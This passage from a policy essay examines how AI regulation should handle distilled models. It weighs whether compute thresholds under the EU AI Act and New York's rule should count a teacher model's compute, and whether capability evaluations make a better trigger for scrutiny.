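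Counting all of the teacher's compute also covers far too many models. It would assign all of Gemini's training compute to the s1 model because of 1,000 examples, and would do the same for a toy model too small to do anything useful with the answers. A rule that counts the teacher's compute therefore needs some minimum for the student. New York's $5 million threshold served as one, despite its other faults.

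### Compute as a first filter

Perhaps the accounting doesn't need to be so exact. The Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, and sees compute as one of several possible triggers for testing a model directly until better measures mature. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy", and the AI Act treats its threshold as a presumption that providers can contest. On this view, the threshold only determines which models to examine more closely through evaluations.

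Testing capabilities directly is especially attractive for distilled models because their abilities are uneven. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student gained more than 50 points on competition mathematics but got slightly worse at recalling little-known facts. Its total compute, with or without R1's, would not have predicted this. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network directly measures the abilities that concern lawmakers.

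A compute threshold can flag harmless models and miss capable ones, but evaluations correct only the first mistake. A provider whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has good reason to show that it is harmless, while a provider whose capable distilled model falls below it has no reason to come forward, so the model goes untested. Leaving out the teacher's compute causes capable models to be missed in this way. Compute therefore works as a filter for distilled models only if something else can also trigger an evaluation.

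The European power to designate models is one such trigger, though it depends on someone noticing the model. Another would be a lower compute threshold for models trained on a stronger model's output. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to six, the European threshold for student models would be 1.7 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to disclose their teacher models, and those who broke a rival's terms to get the data would be the least willing to disclose them.

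Regulators can't yet rely on evaluations alone either. The Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. Evaluations also require a finished or nearly finished model, whereas a compute estimate is available before training begins. Late testing is tolerable for a model sold through a company's own service, because the company can restrict access afterwards, but nobody can recall a student's weights once a developer has released them.
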